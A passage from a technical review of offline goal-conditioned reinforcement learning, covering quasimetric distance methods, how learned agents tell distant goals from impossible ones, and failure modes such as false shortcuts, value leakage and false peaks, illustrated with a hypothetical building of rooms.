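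Despite the weaker guarantee, MQE did much better in practice. Zheng and colleagues compared eight methods on 95 OGBench tasks, including a new maze that takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. In the table below, "short recordings" means that no recording covers the whole route, so the agent has to combine several.

| Success rate (%) | QRL | TMD | MQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, giant maze | 69 | 40 | 73 |
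| Moving point, giant maze, short recordings | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0.4 | 3 | 35 |
| Four-legged robot, 4,000-step maze, short recordings | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0.4 | 6 | 27 |
| Average over all 95 tasks | 10 | 13 | 36 |

QRL nearly matches MQE when the agent is a simple point, even on long routes, but it fails when the agent also has to control a body with many joints. The second-best method on average, at 19%, was a two-level method that first picks an intermediate goal and then the actions, without using a quasimetric network. It beat MQE on most of the object-manipulation tasks with camera images, in one case by 60% to 18%.

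In the experiments with the humanoid robot, the success rate also depended strongly on the length of the jumps. Always jumping exactly one step gave a success rate of 0%, always jumping 50 steps gave 2%, and the mixture gave 27%. Leaving out the rule about actions, or replacing it with the expectile loss described earlier, reduced the rate to between 8% and 11%.

Zheng and colleagues then tried MQE on a real robot arm. The recordings showed the arm moving one object at a time, and the goal image showed the result of moving several. The arm moved two objects correctly in 10 of 15 attempts, three objects in 4 attempts and four objects in 2 attempts. The best competing method succeeded in 6, 1 and 0 attempts. These results show that the learned distances are good enough to choose actions, but they don't show what distance the network would give an impossible goal.

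### Rules about how the agent can move

QRL, TMD and MQE learn from recorded steps, which cover only some of the possible moves in each state. Two methods from 2026 add general rules about motion, which can apply even where the data contain no suitable step.

Giammarino and Qureshi base their rule on the *Eikonal equation*. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, describe it as follows. If an agent can move at a speed of 1 in any direction, moving straight towards the goal reduces the remaining distance by 1 per unit of time. The learned distance should therefore change at a rate of exactly 1 as the state changes:

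$$\lVert \nabla_s d(s,g) \rVert = 1$$

Training still pushes states apart, as in QRL, but this rule replaces the limits on recorded steps. It applies to any state and goal, so the network gets much more information from each recording.

The rule assumes that every direction is equally easy, and its derivation assumes that the optimal cost is finite and doesn't jump suddenly. Both assumptions fail in the building at the drop between B and C. If the rule held at every point along a line from the floor of C up to the ledge of B, the distance from C to B could not exceed the length of that line, and the agent would seem able to climb back up. Training samples states only from the recordings, so the rule may never be applied at the ledge, but it also gives the network no information about the barrier.

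The method by Yamada and colleagues, called ReQRL, replaces "any direction" with the changes of state that the agent can actually produce in a short time $\tau$. Let $\mathcal{R}_\tau(s)$ be the set of these changes, which the method estimates from the data. The best of them should bring the agent closer to the goal by exactly $\tau$:

$$\sup_{\delta \in \mathcal{R}_\tau(s)} \left\langle -\nabla_s d(s,g),\, \delta \right\rangle = \tau$$

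The paper illustrates why $\tau$ shouldn't be too short with a simplified car that can turn and drive but can't slide sideways. If the car turns, drives forward, turns back and reverses, spending 0.5 time units on each move, it ends up 0.25 to the side of where it started after 2 time units. A rule based only on the car's possible velocities at one instant would not limit how much a sideways shift can change the distance to the goal. With $\tau = 2$, the rule limits that change to at most 2 for a sideways shift of 0.25.

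A separate rule applies at walls, where the space in which the agent can move ends. There, the learned distance must not get shorter in the outward direction, so driving into a wall never counts as progress. This rule treats all directions as equally easy. The authors accept this simplification because it saves them from working out the agent's best move at the wall.

The derivation requires an environment without random outcomes. It also treats the learned distance as linear over the time $\tau$, and it matches the exact condition only where the agent's best short move doesn't run into a wall. Yamada and colleagues report that ReQRL mostly outperforms QRL and the Eikonal method on OGBench and matches or exceeds other recent methods on many tasks.

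For goals like F, the method has to tell a wall from an opening. ReQRL estimates the edges of the space from recorded data, so a doorway that no recording passes through could look just like a wall. The rule would then push up the learned distance to F, as it should for the sealed room E.

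## Telling an impossible goal from one missing from the data

For goals like E, F and P, every estimate described so far is a guess based on similar-looking inputs, and better training doesn't necessarily improve it. No method can reliably tell the sealed room E from the unused room F using only the recordings.

### Two buildings with the same recordings

In a second building, E and F have changed places, so the corridor leads from D to E and F has no way in. The walker that made the recordings never enters the corridor, so it would have made the same recordings, with the same probabilities, in both buildings. A network trained on the same recordings gives the same answer about F in both, but F is reachable only in the first building, so the answer is wrong in one of them.

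Answering at random doesn't avoid the problem. If a method accepts F with probability $p$, it is wrong with probability $1-p$ in the first building and $p$ in the second. The larger of these is at least one half, so no method has a lower worst-case error than a fair coin toss. The argument applies to values, distances and classifiers, because each gives a yes-or-no answer once someone sets a cut-off.

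It covers A as well. Suppose a third building has a ladder from C up to B that the walker never climbed. The recordings would again be the same. They show only that no recorded move leads from C or D to A, which is also true of E, F and P.

The network's outputs for E and F will still differ because the pictures differ, but that difference comes from how the network generalises from the recorded rooms to two new pictures. The network ranks the right room higher only by luck, or if the pictures contain a clue that it has learned to use.

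The argument assumes that the learner uses only the recordings and that the recordings are the same whichever room is sealed. Relaxing either assumption can let the learner tell the two rooms apart.

Exploration removes the second premise, because one step into the corridor produces a recording that is possible in only one of the two buildings. Exploration can also prove that a goal is impossible. If the recordings include every action in C, D and F, and all of these actions lead to C, D or F, then an agent in C can never leave those three rooms. A, E and P are therefore impossible to reach from C, and the agent can work this out without a picture of any of them.

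If outcomes are random, no finite number of failed attempts proves that a goal is impossible. The sticking door described earlier opens on 1% of pushes, so it stays shut for 100 pushes in a row 37% of the time. A hundred failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of opening is below about 3% per push. Exploration can also be irreversible, as the drop from B to C shows. An agent that learns from offline data can't explore at all.

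Knowledge from other environments weakens the first premise. If a learner has recordings from a hundred similar buildings, and unused corridors there usually led to rooms like F, the two buildings are no longer equally plausible. A high score for F is then right in most such buildings, but F may still be unreachable in this one. Zhao (2025) acknowledges a related limit in the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Its methods suit new environments that follow the same local rules as the training environments, but not those where the rules are unknown or different. An agent trained in buildings where every drop was one-way would wrongly reject A in the building with the ladder.

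Visible regularities such as doors can also help. If the picture of F shows a doorway and the picture of E shows four blank walls, a person would correctly guess that F can be reached and E cannot. A network trained only on this building has little basis for that guess, because all four recorded rooms have doors. That includes A and B, the only recorded rooms that are ever out of reach, which can't be reached from C and D. The network needs examples from buildings where having a door correlates with being reachable, and the camera has to happen to face the door.

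Regularities in movement are easier to learn. They probably helped Wang and colleagues' network fill the gaps between recorded states in the MountainCar study, but the end of an unexplored corridor has no neighbouring states in the data on its far side.

### Why hindsight relabelling makes this harder

The two buildings limit what any method can learn. Common training practice falls well short of that limit because it leaves out impossible goals that the recordings could supply.

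Hindsight relabelling usually takes its goals only from later states, so every example is a success. A network that outputs "reachable" for every pair of states makes no mistakes on such data, and training never corrects its output for C and A.

A variant draws the new goal from anywhere in the same recording, including earlier states. The recording A, B, C, D then pairs D with A, which can't be reached from D, but also with C, which is one step away. Both goals come before D in the recording, so the learning rule has to determine reachability from something other than their order. Short recordings contain few distant goals, which limits both forms. Zhao and colleagues point out that an evaluator trained only on short recordings may also be wrong about distant goals that the agent can reach.

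### Random goals as negatives or as undecided cases

The simplest way to get harder examples is to pair a state with a goal from another recording, but it is less obvious what the learner should conclude from such a pair.

Contrastive learning treats random pairs as negatives. In the building, 8 of the 12 ordered pairs of different recorded rooms have a route from the first room to the second. If the learner drew these pairs equally often and labelled them all unreachable, two thirds of the labels would be wrong.

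The alternative is to leave the pair undecided. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for robot videos in *Dream What I Can*. They take half of their training goals from later frames of the same video and half from other videos, "without treating cross-trajectory goals as necessarily unreachable". They train a goal-conditioned value with the step penalty and convert it into the equivalent arrival value, a score $R$ between 0 and 1. The goals from other videos have no labels, so the temporal-difference updates described earlier determine their scores. These updates spread value from one recording to another when D is the goal, and they push the scores of C and D towards 0 when A is the goal.

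Gao and colleagues describe the result as a proxy for *dataset-supported reachability*, which depends on how readily the recorded behaviour could get from one state to another. They assume that the robot's controller can do roughly what the recordings show. In a building without randomness, a goal with this support is reachable because a chain of recorded moves leads to it, but a goal without it may be reachable too. F has no such support from C, and neither do A, E and P.

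When their system prepares its training data, it never needs a low score to reject a goal. It uses the score to choose intermediate goals from a demonstration video, with a penalty of $-\log R$ for each jump. Every candidate is a later frame of the same video, so the robot, or the person controlling it, did reach all of them. The score therefore ranks jumps by difficulty. They also clip $R$ at a small positive number, so even an impossible jump would have a finite penalty. With their discount of 0.95, a goal 100 frames away has an exact score of only 0.006, which is hard to distinguish from 0.

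*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* goes a step further and trains a classifier on the undecided pairs. It uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, a technique for data that contain confirmed positives and a mixture of unknown cases but no confirmed negatives. The positives are hindsight pairs, and the unknown cases are random pairs. The classifier's output $c$ lies between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

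$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log c] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-c)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-c)]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ averages over the positives, $\mathbb{E}_U$ averages over the random pairs, and $\eta$ is the assumed share of random pairs that are reachable. (The paper prints a maximum where its signs call for a minimum. The formula above is the standard version.) The first term raises the scores of hindsight pairs. The second lowers the scores of random pairs, after subtracting the part of the penalty expected to come from the reachable pairs among them.

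The subtraction is accurate only if $\eta$ is right and reachable random pairs resemble hindsight pairs. The paper sets $\eta$ to 0.5 for every task, but the true share in the building would be two thirds. Each hindsight pair comes from a single recording, so its two states are likely to be closer together than those of a pair connected only by combining several recordings. The classifier's only input is the goal-conditioned value, so it can't separate distant goals from impossible ones any better than that value does.

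The paper uses the classifier to decide how often each random goal appears in training, not to classify goals accurately, and it treats losing a reachable goal as worse than keeping an unreachable one. The weight of a goal with score $c$ is proportional to $e^{c}$, which lies between 1 and 2.72, so a goal with a score of 0 appears about 37% as often as one with a score of 1.

This mild reweighting helped on most of the six simulated robot tasks. When half the recordings came from an expert, it raised the average return on a block-turning task from 32.8 to 49.4 for one learning algorithm. When only a tenth came from an expert, it raised the return on a pushing task from 4.6 to 28.3. A map of a small maze shows lower weights in areas that the agent can't reach, but the paper gives no error rate for the classifier. These results support using the weights to aid training, but using them to check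 whether an individual goal can be reached would need much stronger evidence.

### The feasibility evaluator

To check goals, Zhao and colleagues added a network called the *feasibility evaluator* to an existing planner. It uses the agent's moves and the targets proposed by the planner's generator to estimate how many steps the agent's policy will need to reach each target. The planner can then reject targets that the agent is unlikely to reach.

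For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$ and a target $g$, the evaluator updates its estimate with

$$D_\pi(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D_\pi(s',g)$$

The estimate on the right is 0 if $s'$ satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode ends in $s'$ without satisfying it. The estimate also depends on an action. The first action is the recorded one and the policy chooses the later ones, so the evaluator can learn from moves the policy wouldn't have made.

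The network outputs $D_\pi$, a distribution over numbers of steps, as a histogram with 16 bins. Bins 1 to 15 hold the probabilities of arriving after exactly that many steps, and bin 16 holds the remaining probability, including that of never arriving. An update shifts the next state's histogram one bin to the right. For any $h$ up to 15, the sum of the first $h$ bins is the probability of arriving within $h$ steps, so a single network works for planners with different step budgets.

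In the building, suppose the target is A and the untrained network spreads the probability evenly over the bins for both C and D. The recordings contain only moves between C and D, so an exact update gives each room the other's histogram, shifted up by one bin. After one round, bin 1 is empty. After 15 rounds, all the probability is in bin 16, whereas the false discounted value in the earlier example needed 459 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its size. A real network takes longer than 15 rounds because it moves only part of the way at each update, but the probability has to move at most 15 bins.

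The drawback is that bin 16 combines distant and impossible targets. Opposite corners of a 12 by 12 grid are 22 moves apart, so a target that far away has the same ideal histogram as an impossible one. This matters more for a user who asks for a distant goal than for a planner that looks for nearby intermediate targets.

The update can identify impossible targets only if training includes them. Zhao and colleagues therefore mix three sources of targets:

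| Source of the target | Share | Possible target for the move from C to D |
|---|---|---|
| Any state in the same episode | 50% | D, or A if the episode started there |
| Any state from other episodes on the same map | 25% | A, even if this episode started in C |
| The planner's own generator | 25% | P |

They don't label any of these targets as possible or impossible. The only extra information is a test of whether a state satisfies a target. No recorded state satisfies P, so the updates push its probability into bin 16. Targets from other episodes matter most for irreversible steps. In the sword-and-shield game, if the player took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, a state with only the shield becomes a target for a player who holds only the sword.

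The generator proposes its targets during training, so the examples stay current as it changes. Same-episode targets remain the largest share of the examples because nearby reachable targets matter most for planning, and every impossible target takes up training that could have improved the estimates for reachable ones.

### The eight experiments

Zhao and colleagues used the sword-and-shield game and a second grid game without the two items, in which the player only has to cross the lava to a goal. In the second game, every impossible target is a non-existent one. The agents trained for 1.5 million steps in total on 50 maps, which measured 12 by 12 squares in the main experiments. Zhao and colleagues then tested the planners on 20 new maps at each of four difficulty levels. In the sword-and-shield tests, the player started without either item at the edge furthest from the monster. Each result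 is an average over 20 runs.

The evaluator assisted three kinds of agent. *Skipper* generates a set of candidate states, estimates the values of travelling between them, and chooses which one to head for next. *LEAP*, the planner by Nasiriany and colleagues, searches for a complete sequence of intermediate goals. *Dyna* uses imagined one-step moves as extra training data and doesn't plan when it acts. The 5% cut-off mentioned earlier applied to these moves.

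| | Agent | Game | Effect of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipper | Sword and shield | Smaller errors, fewer impossible targets chosen, better play on new maps |
| 2 | LEAP | Sword and shield, 8 by 8 | Fewer impossible targets in plans, better play on new maps |
| 3 | Skipper | Lava only | Smaller errors and better play, from an already high level |
| 4 | LEAP | Lava only | Fewer impossible targets, larger gain than in experiment 2 |
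| 5 | Dyna | Sword and shield | More accurate values, better play on the training maps |
| 6 | Dyna | Lava only | Same as experiment 5 |
| 7 | Random walk | Sword and shield | Smaller errors for targets of up to five squares |
| 8 | Random walk | Lava only | Same as experiment 7 |

The errors in the table are differences between the estimated and exact distances. The researchers present the results as curves and give few numbers, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

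About 3% of the states that Skipper's generator network proposed did not exist, and about 5% were unreachable. These rates depend on how the generator learns. Generators trained only on later states in an episode proposed fewer unreachable states than those trained on any state in the episode.

Even a low rate of impossible targets can seriously harm LEAP, because one impossible target makes the whole sequence fail. If each target had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, a sequence of three would contain at least one impossible target 22% of the time. The search probably makes this worse, because it selects sequences that look short, including those with false shortcuts. On the 12 by 12 sword-and-shield maps, LEAP failed so often that the researchers moved the experiment to 8 by 8 maps.

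The appendix compares different mixtures of training targets. More generated targets led to smaller errors for non-existent states, and more targets from other episodes led to smaller errors for unreachable ones. In the sword-and-shield game, Skipper played best on new maps with an equal mixture of same-episode and other-episode targets. An equal mixture of same-episode and generated targets was best for Skipper in the lava game and for LEAP in the sword-and-shield game. The 50/25/25 mixture was a compromise for cases where the kind of impossible target to expect is unknown.

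Improving one kind of estimate could worsen another. In the sword-and-shield game, generated targets seemed to make Skipper's estimates for reachable states less accurate, although they made LEAP's more accurate. With Dyna, the share of rejected moves stabilized as the generator and the evaluator learned, but this doesn't show how many of the rejections were correct.

There is little evidence outside grid games. Zhao and colleagues also attached the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that trains on imagined trajectories, and tested it on Atari games. The gains after 100,000 steps were negligible. The researchers suggest that the agent's latent states were still changing too much for the evaluator to adapt, but they lacked the computing power to test this with longer runs.

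The Atari experiment also lacked an exact test for whether the agent had reached its target. In the grid games, a state either matches the target or doesn't, but DreamerV2's latent states rarely repeat exactly. The researchers therefore counted a target as reached if the current and target latent states, and the agent's predictions from them, were close enough. If that tolerance is too wide, a picture like P counts as reached when the agent arrives somewhere similar, and the evaluator learns that P is feasible.

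### Whether the evaluator would reject room F

Suppose someone adds pictures of E, F and P to the evaluator's training targets, as its generator might. No recorded state satisfies any of them. If the policy uses only recorded moves, the updates push all three into bin 16, and the evaluator rejects them. Rejecting F is correct for that policy, which never enters the corridor, but wrong for a user who wants to know whether F can be reached at all.

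If the policy would take the corridor, the answer is less certain. The estimate for C then depends on the estimate for entering the corridor from D, and no recorded move corrects that second estimate. F's score is a guess by the network, and so is E's if the policy also tries the corridor when the goal is E. The recordings don't distinguish the two rooms in either case.

Zhao and colleagues list the mistake of judging a reachable target infeasible, and warn that it may lead an agent to choose riskier alternatives. They address this by adding targets from other episodes. This helps with a distant room that some other episode visited, but not with F, which no episode visited.

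Their experiments contain few, if any, rooms like F. On the training maps of the main planning experiments, episodes could start in any state that doesn't end the game, and each map had about 30,000 steps of data. A 12 by 12 map has at most 576 combinations of position and items, so the data averaged at least about 52 steps per combination. Almost every possible state therefore appeared in the data, and "never recorded" meant nearly the same as "impossible", unlike in the building.

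The new maps test unfamiliar goals better, and the improved play there suggests that the evaluator learned something general. But the player sees the whole map, including the lava and the items, and the rules are the same on every map, so a network can in principle work out whether a route exists. A photograph of F shows only one room, which is closer to what a robot's camera provides.

Once the agent can explore, wrongly rejecting a goal may also keep it from collecting the data that would correct the mistake. A planner that always discards F won't send the agent down the corridor to reach it, so the recordings continue to lack F. Zhao and colleagues let an agent with no acceptable targets generate new ones or explore at random, and random moves would eventually take it into the corridor.

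*Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that explore large games. A designer gives the agent a very long list of candidate goals, such as every word that might appear on the screen. The agent removes any goal it has never observed, any goal whose estimated value is too low from every sampled state, and any goal it reaches equally often whether it seeks or avoids it. These rules would remove E, F and P. They would keep A, even for an agent in C, because A has a high value from B. The agent considers its current position later, when it picks the closest of several rarely reached goals.

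The same method estimates values from only a small sample of the stored moves. If no move in the sample reaches a goal, the method does the opposite and keeps the goal, because the goal may well be common in the rest of the data. There is much less reason to think that a goal missing from the agent's whole history can be reached.

Removing F does this agent little harm, because the list is long and F returns to consideration as soon as the agent happens to find it, provided it passes the other two tests. Refusing a user who asks for F does more harm, because the user may have no other goal in mind and the agent won't go looking for the corridor.

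## How learned distances go wrong

No method can tell E from F if no recording enters the corridor. Learned distances also go wrong where the recordings cover the states well enough to settle the answer. A network may treat two distant states as close together, spread a high value to states on the other side of a wall, or count a lucky outcome as a dependable one. It may also give a state where the agent is stuck a higher value than all the states around it. Most of these errors make a goal look closer than it is, and some can make an impossible goal look reachable.

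### False shortcuts

A false shortcut is a learned estimate that two states are close when they are far apart or not connected. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, called these errors "wormholes" because the agent plans as if it could teleport. To reach a distant goal, their agent takes 1,000 of its stored observations, estimates the number of steps between every pair, and links the pairs estimated to be less than 3 steps apart. It then searches these links for the shortest path to the goal, and its goal-conditioned policy heads for the first stop on that path.

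A shortest-path search keeps the lowest total it can find, so it selects errors that make a distance too short and passes over those that make it too long. Suppose 1,000 stored states lie evenly along a corridor 100 steps long, with the agent at one end and the goal at the other. They form 999,000 ordered pairs. If the network wrongly places one pair in a thousand, chosen at random, a single step apart, the search has 999 false links to choose from. Each has a 0.5% chance of starting and ending in the right places to cut the whole trip to 11 steps or fewer, so the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The search almost always returns a route that doesn't exist, even though the network is right about 99.9% of pairs.

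In the building, one false link from C to A is enough to produce a plan for reaching A from C or D.

Storing fewer states produces fewer false links. With 100 states and the same error rate, there would be about ten false links, and the chance of such a phantom route would fall to about 5%. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a memory of 100 observations worked as well as one of 1,000. So in their environment, either short-distance errors were rarer than in this example or their two remedies removed most of them.

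If the reward is −1 per step without a discount, the value of an unreachable goal is minus infinity, which a network can't output. One remedy is to use a histogram of step counts with a catch-all last bin, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' feasibility evaluator. In one study, clipping the values instead made training difficult, and without the histogram the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

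The other remedy is an ensemble. Three networks learn separately from the same data, and the search uses the average or the maximum of their estimates. This raised the success rate by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away. If the networks made their mistakes independently, all three would be wrong about the same pair only once in a billion. Their mistakes aren't independent, because they share training data. When the researchers also shared the image-processing layers to save time, the errors became highly correlated and the wormholes came back. The average worked as well as the maximum, which surprised the researchers, but the cut-off probably explains it. If one network estimates that a pair is 1 step apart and the other two estimate 20, the average is about 14, which is still far above the cut-off of 3.

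The method is sensitive to that cut-off, because the search finds no route if it is too low and more false links get in if it is too high. In simulated houses with a cut-off of 3, the agent reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away. In 22 houses it had not trained in, it reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away but 40% of those 20 steps away. Without the search, the same policy reached less than 20% of goals at 10 steps and almost none at 20.

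### Values that spread through walls

False shortcuts between recorded states often come from the way networks generalise. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and positions on opposite sides of a thin wall are very similar inputs. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the values that a simulated four-legged robot had learned for one goal in a maze. With an ordinary network, high values surrounded the goal, even on the far side of walls, which they call *overgeneralisation*. With QRL, the values followed the corridors.

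Swapping QRL's parts showed that the benefit came from its network design and not from its training objective. The ordinary value-learning method leaked much less when it used QRL's quasimetric network, while QRL's objective with an ordinary network failed to learn usable values. Two other value-learning methods with ordinary networks leaked in the same way, and so did one version of contrastive learning.

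But the quasimetric approach had a serious weakness outside the mazes. The table shows success rates for the ordinary method, QRL, and LAVL, the method Kang and colleagues propose.

| Success rate (%) | Ordinary network | QRL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 50 | 95 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 53 | 5 | 83 |
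| Robot arm, two cubes | 36 | 1 | 42 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Robot arm, drawers, windows and locks | 42 | 5 | 88 |

Kang and colleagues attribute QRL's collapse to its objective, which they found unstable in the robot-arm tasks. A quasimetric network trained with the ordinary objective did not collapse there, but it tended to do worse than an ordinary network trained the same way. As with Q-learning on the simulated arm, the reason may be that values that aren't yet optimal can break the triangle inequality.

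The comparison includes one later quasimetric method, a two-level agent by Giammarino and Qureshi that uses the Eikonal rule. Judged by its best result during training, it reached 99% in the medium and large moving-point mazes with long recordings, level with LAVL or slightly above it. But with the robot arm it reached 12% with one cube and 55% with the drawers and locks, while LAVL reached 85% and 91% under the same scoring. MQE and QRL both use quasimetric networks, so MQE's large lead over QRL suggests that the objective matters more than the network.

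LAVL gives states and goals separate encoders, $\varphi_S$ and $\varphi_G$, and uses the straight-line distance between their outputs:

$$V(s,g) = -\lVert \varphi_S(s) - \varphi_G(g) \rVert$$

This is a good design for mazes in which the agent can always walk back the way it came, but it handles one-way drops badly. Write $d$ for $-V$. The rule that a straight line is the shortest path gives

$$d(C,A) \le d(C,C) + d(A,C) + d(A,A)$$

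At a discount of 0.99, the exact value of $d(C,A)$ is 100, because A is unreachable from C, and that of $d(A,C)$ is 1.99. The network can match both only if $d(C,C)$ and $d(A,A)$ add up to at least 98. Its estimates would then put an agent that is already in A or C very far from the room it is in. If the network gets $d(C,C)$ and $d(A,A)$ right, it must give $d(A,C)$ and $d(C,A)$ about the same value.

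LAVL's extra training rule causes similar trouble. It penalises a value that changes by much more than 1 over a single recorded step, which raised success in one giant maze from 35% to 95%. But with A as the goal, and at the mazes' discount of 0.999, the exact value falls from −1 at B to −1,000 after the drop to C. The rule would pull C's value up towards B's. This doesn't contradict the success rates, because the tests use reachable goals.

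Kang and colleagues also measured how well the values ordered the states along an expert's route to a goal. Their score was the fraction of pairs in which the later state had the higher value, so perfect values score 1 and random ones 0.5. In long mazes, the scores of ordinary networks fell towards 0.5 as the discount approached 1. Values need a discount close to 1 to distinguish a distant goal from an impossible one, so the setting that allows this in theory can make the learned values unreliable.

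### Luck mistaken for choice

Suppose that in each of two rooms, half the recorded agents reached a goal and half fell into a pit. The first room has two doors, one to the goal and one to the pit, and half the agents took each door. The second has a single door, and a hidden mechanism sends the agent to the goal half the time and to the pit otherwise. The value should be close to 1 in the first room, because an agent can choose the door to the goal, but 0.5 in the second, because an agent there can't control where it ends up.

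Expectile learning often can't tell the rooms apart. In the version that many goal-conditioned agents use, the network learns $V$ directly from recorded moves, without estimating the value of each action. Ignoring the discount, let the goal be worth 1 and the pit 0, and let $p$ be the share of recordings that arrived. The expectile loss is then smallest at

$$V = \frac{\kappa p}{\kappa p + (1-\kappa)(1-p)}$$

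Here $\kappa$ is the setting that favours good outcomes. Kang and colleagues use 0.9 in mazes and 0.7 for robot arms.

| Chance of arriving | True value of the gamble | Learned at $\kappa = 0.7$ | Learned at $\kappa = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

At $\kappa = 0.9$, the learned value of 0.9 is nearly right for the room with two doors but far too high for the gamble. Repeated gambles increase the relative error. An agent that must win ten fair coin flips in a row has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the goal, but the learned value is 0.35.

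Learning a separate value for each action removes much of the bias in principle, because the network first averages over the outcomes of each action and applies the expectile only between actions. This works if the recordings contain each action several times. But a robot's recorded movements are almost never exactly the same twice, so there may be only one outcome per action, and a lucky outcome still makes the action look better than it is.

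The error mainly affects goals that the agent can reach, but only rarely. It doesn't make impossible goals look reachable, because if no recorded outcome leads to the goal, there are no lucky outcomes to overweight and the exact solution stays at 0.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call the result a "path mirage" in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it in mazes where a teleporter sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit may lead to an area from which the goal is unreachable. A planner that used ordinary learned values as distances kept choosing the teleporters and succeeded about 33% of the time. The formula shows why teleporters look attractive. If one exit in three leads to the goal, the learned value at $\kappa = 0.9$ is 0.82, which at a discount of 0.99 is the same as the value of a safe 20-step route. The true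 value is 1/3, the same as that of a safe 109-step route. A planner using the learned value would therefore choose the teleporter over a safe 60-step route, even though the safe route is better.

One repair, branch-aware graph planning, looks for the places where recordings diverge. A network predicts the next five steps of a recording, and the method picks landmarks from the states where those predictions are most uncertain, such as the area around a teleporter. For each landmark, it collects all the regions that recorded agents reached after passing it. The planner weights each link to the landmark by how far these regions, on average, set the agent back from its goal, and drops the link if any of them has no route to the goal. It calculates distances by adding up short hops between landmarks, because single estimates over long distances are less reliable.

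In five teleporter tests, this method reached 90% to 99% of the goals, while seven other methods reached between 2% and 53%. Among those seven, the quasimetric methods QRL and TMD reached 2% to 35% and 27% to 50%, although TMD's theory covers random environments. Bae and colleagues report their own method at the best settings they found, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 37 points. When they replaced only the new link costs with ordinary value-based ones, average success on two of the tests fell from 91% to 44%.

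The repair can instead overestimate distances. The plank from D to the balcony holds 99 times in 100. If the recordings include one fall, the pit is among the regions that follow the plank, and because no route leads from the pit to the balcony, the formula gives the link an infinite distance. A planner that uses this formula would reject a goal that the agent almost always reaches. The formula also accounts only for outcomes in the recordings, so a plank that never broke in them would look safe.

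### False peaks

An agent that follows a learned value function moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value. Suppose values have leaked through a wall, and the agent stands in the corner closest to a goal on the other side. Every step out of the corner lowers the value, so the agent stays there.

Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, define this kind of trap exactly. A state $s^*$ is a false peak if

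$$\max_{s'} V(s') \;>\; V(s^*) \;>\; \max_{s' \in T(s^*),\; s' \neq s^*} V(s')$$

where $T(s^*)$ is the set of states that the agent can reach in one step. The left side says that $s^*$ isn't the best state overall, and the right side says that it beats everything within one step. The *depth* of a peak is the largest number of steps within which the agent can't find a higher value.

Exact values have no such peaks. Under the arrival reward, the exact value of any state other than the goal is $\gamma$ times the average value of the states that the best action leads to. If the value is above 0, that average must be higher, so at least one next state has a higher value. A state with value 0 can't be a peak, because no value is lower. For an impossible goal, the exact values are 0 everywhere the agent can go. A peak away from the goal is therefore always an estimation error, and finding one shows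 that the values around it are wrong, even if the true values are unknown.

Bagatella and Martius trained 30 value networks in each of four simulated environments and let a planner follow them to see how much harm false peaks do. In most of the environments, successful attempts passed through fewer false peaks than failed ones. The difference faded in a pushing task that needed only short plans. The counts are noisy because they found the peaks by comparing sampled states and predicted next states. This association doesn't show that false peaks cause failure.

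An agent can escape a shallow peak by looking further ahead. A planner with an exact model of the environment, a perfect search and the option of staying put will stay on a peak if it looks no further ahead than the peak's depth. If it looks further ahead than the depth of the deepest peak, it will always find a higher value. A policy network that only compares next states is like a planner that looks one step ahead, so any peak can trap it.

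To handle deep peaks, Bagatella and Martius rebuild long-range values from short-range ones. They connect sampled states with links weighted by learned values, remove the links with the lowest values, and multiply the values along a route to the goal. The paper takes the minimum over routes, but with values below 1 the shortest route has the largest product. This method clearly improved success in the two environments with long tasks.

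The method also can't identify unreachable goals. It raises its threshold for weak links only until raising it further would disconnect the agent from the goal, so a route always remains, even to a room that the agent can't enter.

A false peak can also lead an agent to give up on a goal it could reach. The exploring agent by Yang and colleagues drops a goal when the value falls below its starting level. Any path away from a false peak lowers the value at first, so an agent that starts there would drop the goal on the way.

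### The range at which distances hold up

Even without knowing the true distances, one can check whether the learned ones are consistent with each other. If the learned distance from $a$ to $c$ is greater than the sum of the learned distances from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, at least one of the three is wrong. Opryshko and colleagues checked a million random triples of states, then another million in which all the estimated distances were below a limit they call the trust region.

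| Method | Groups that break the rule, all distances | Average excess | Groups that break the rule, nearby states | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL (two-level value learning) | 0.2–1.3% | 586–588 steps | 9–13% | 1.2–3.1 steps |
| GCIQL (one-level value learning) | 0.4–5.6% | 575–576 steps | 8% | 1.2 steps |
| QRL | 0.7% | 0.001 steps | 0.2–0.3% | 0.002 steps |

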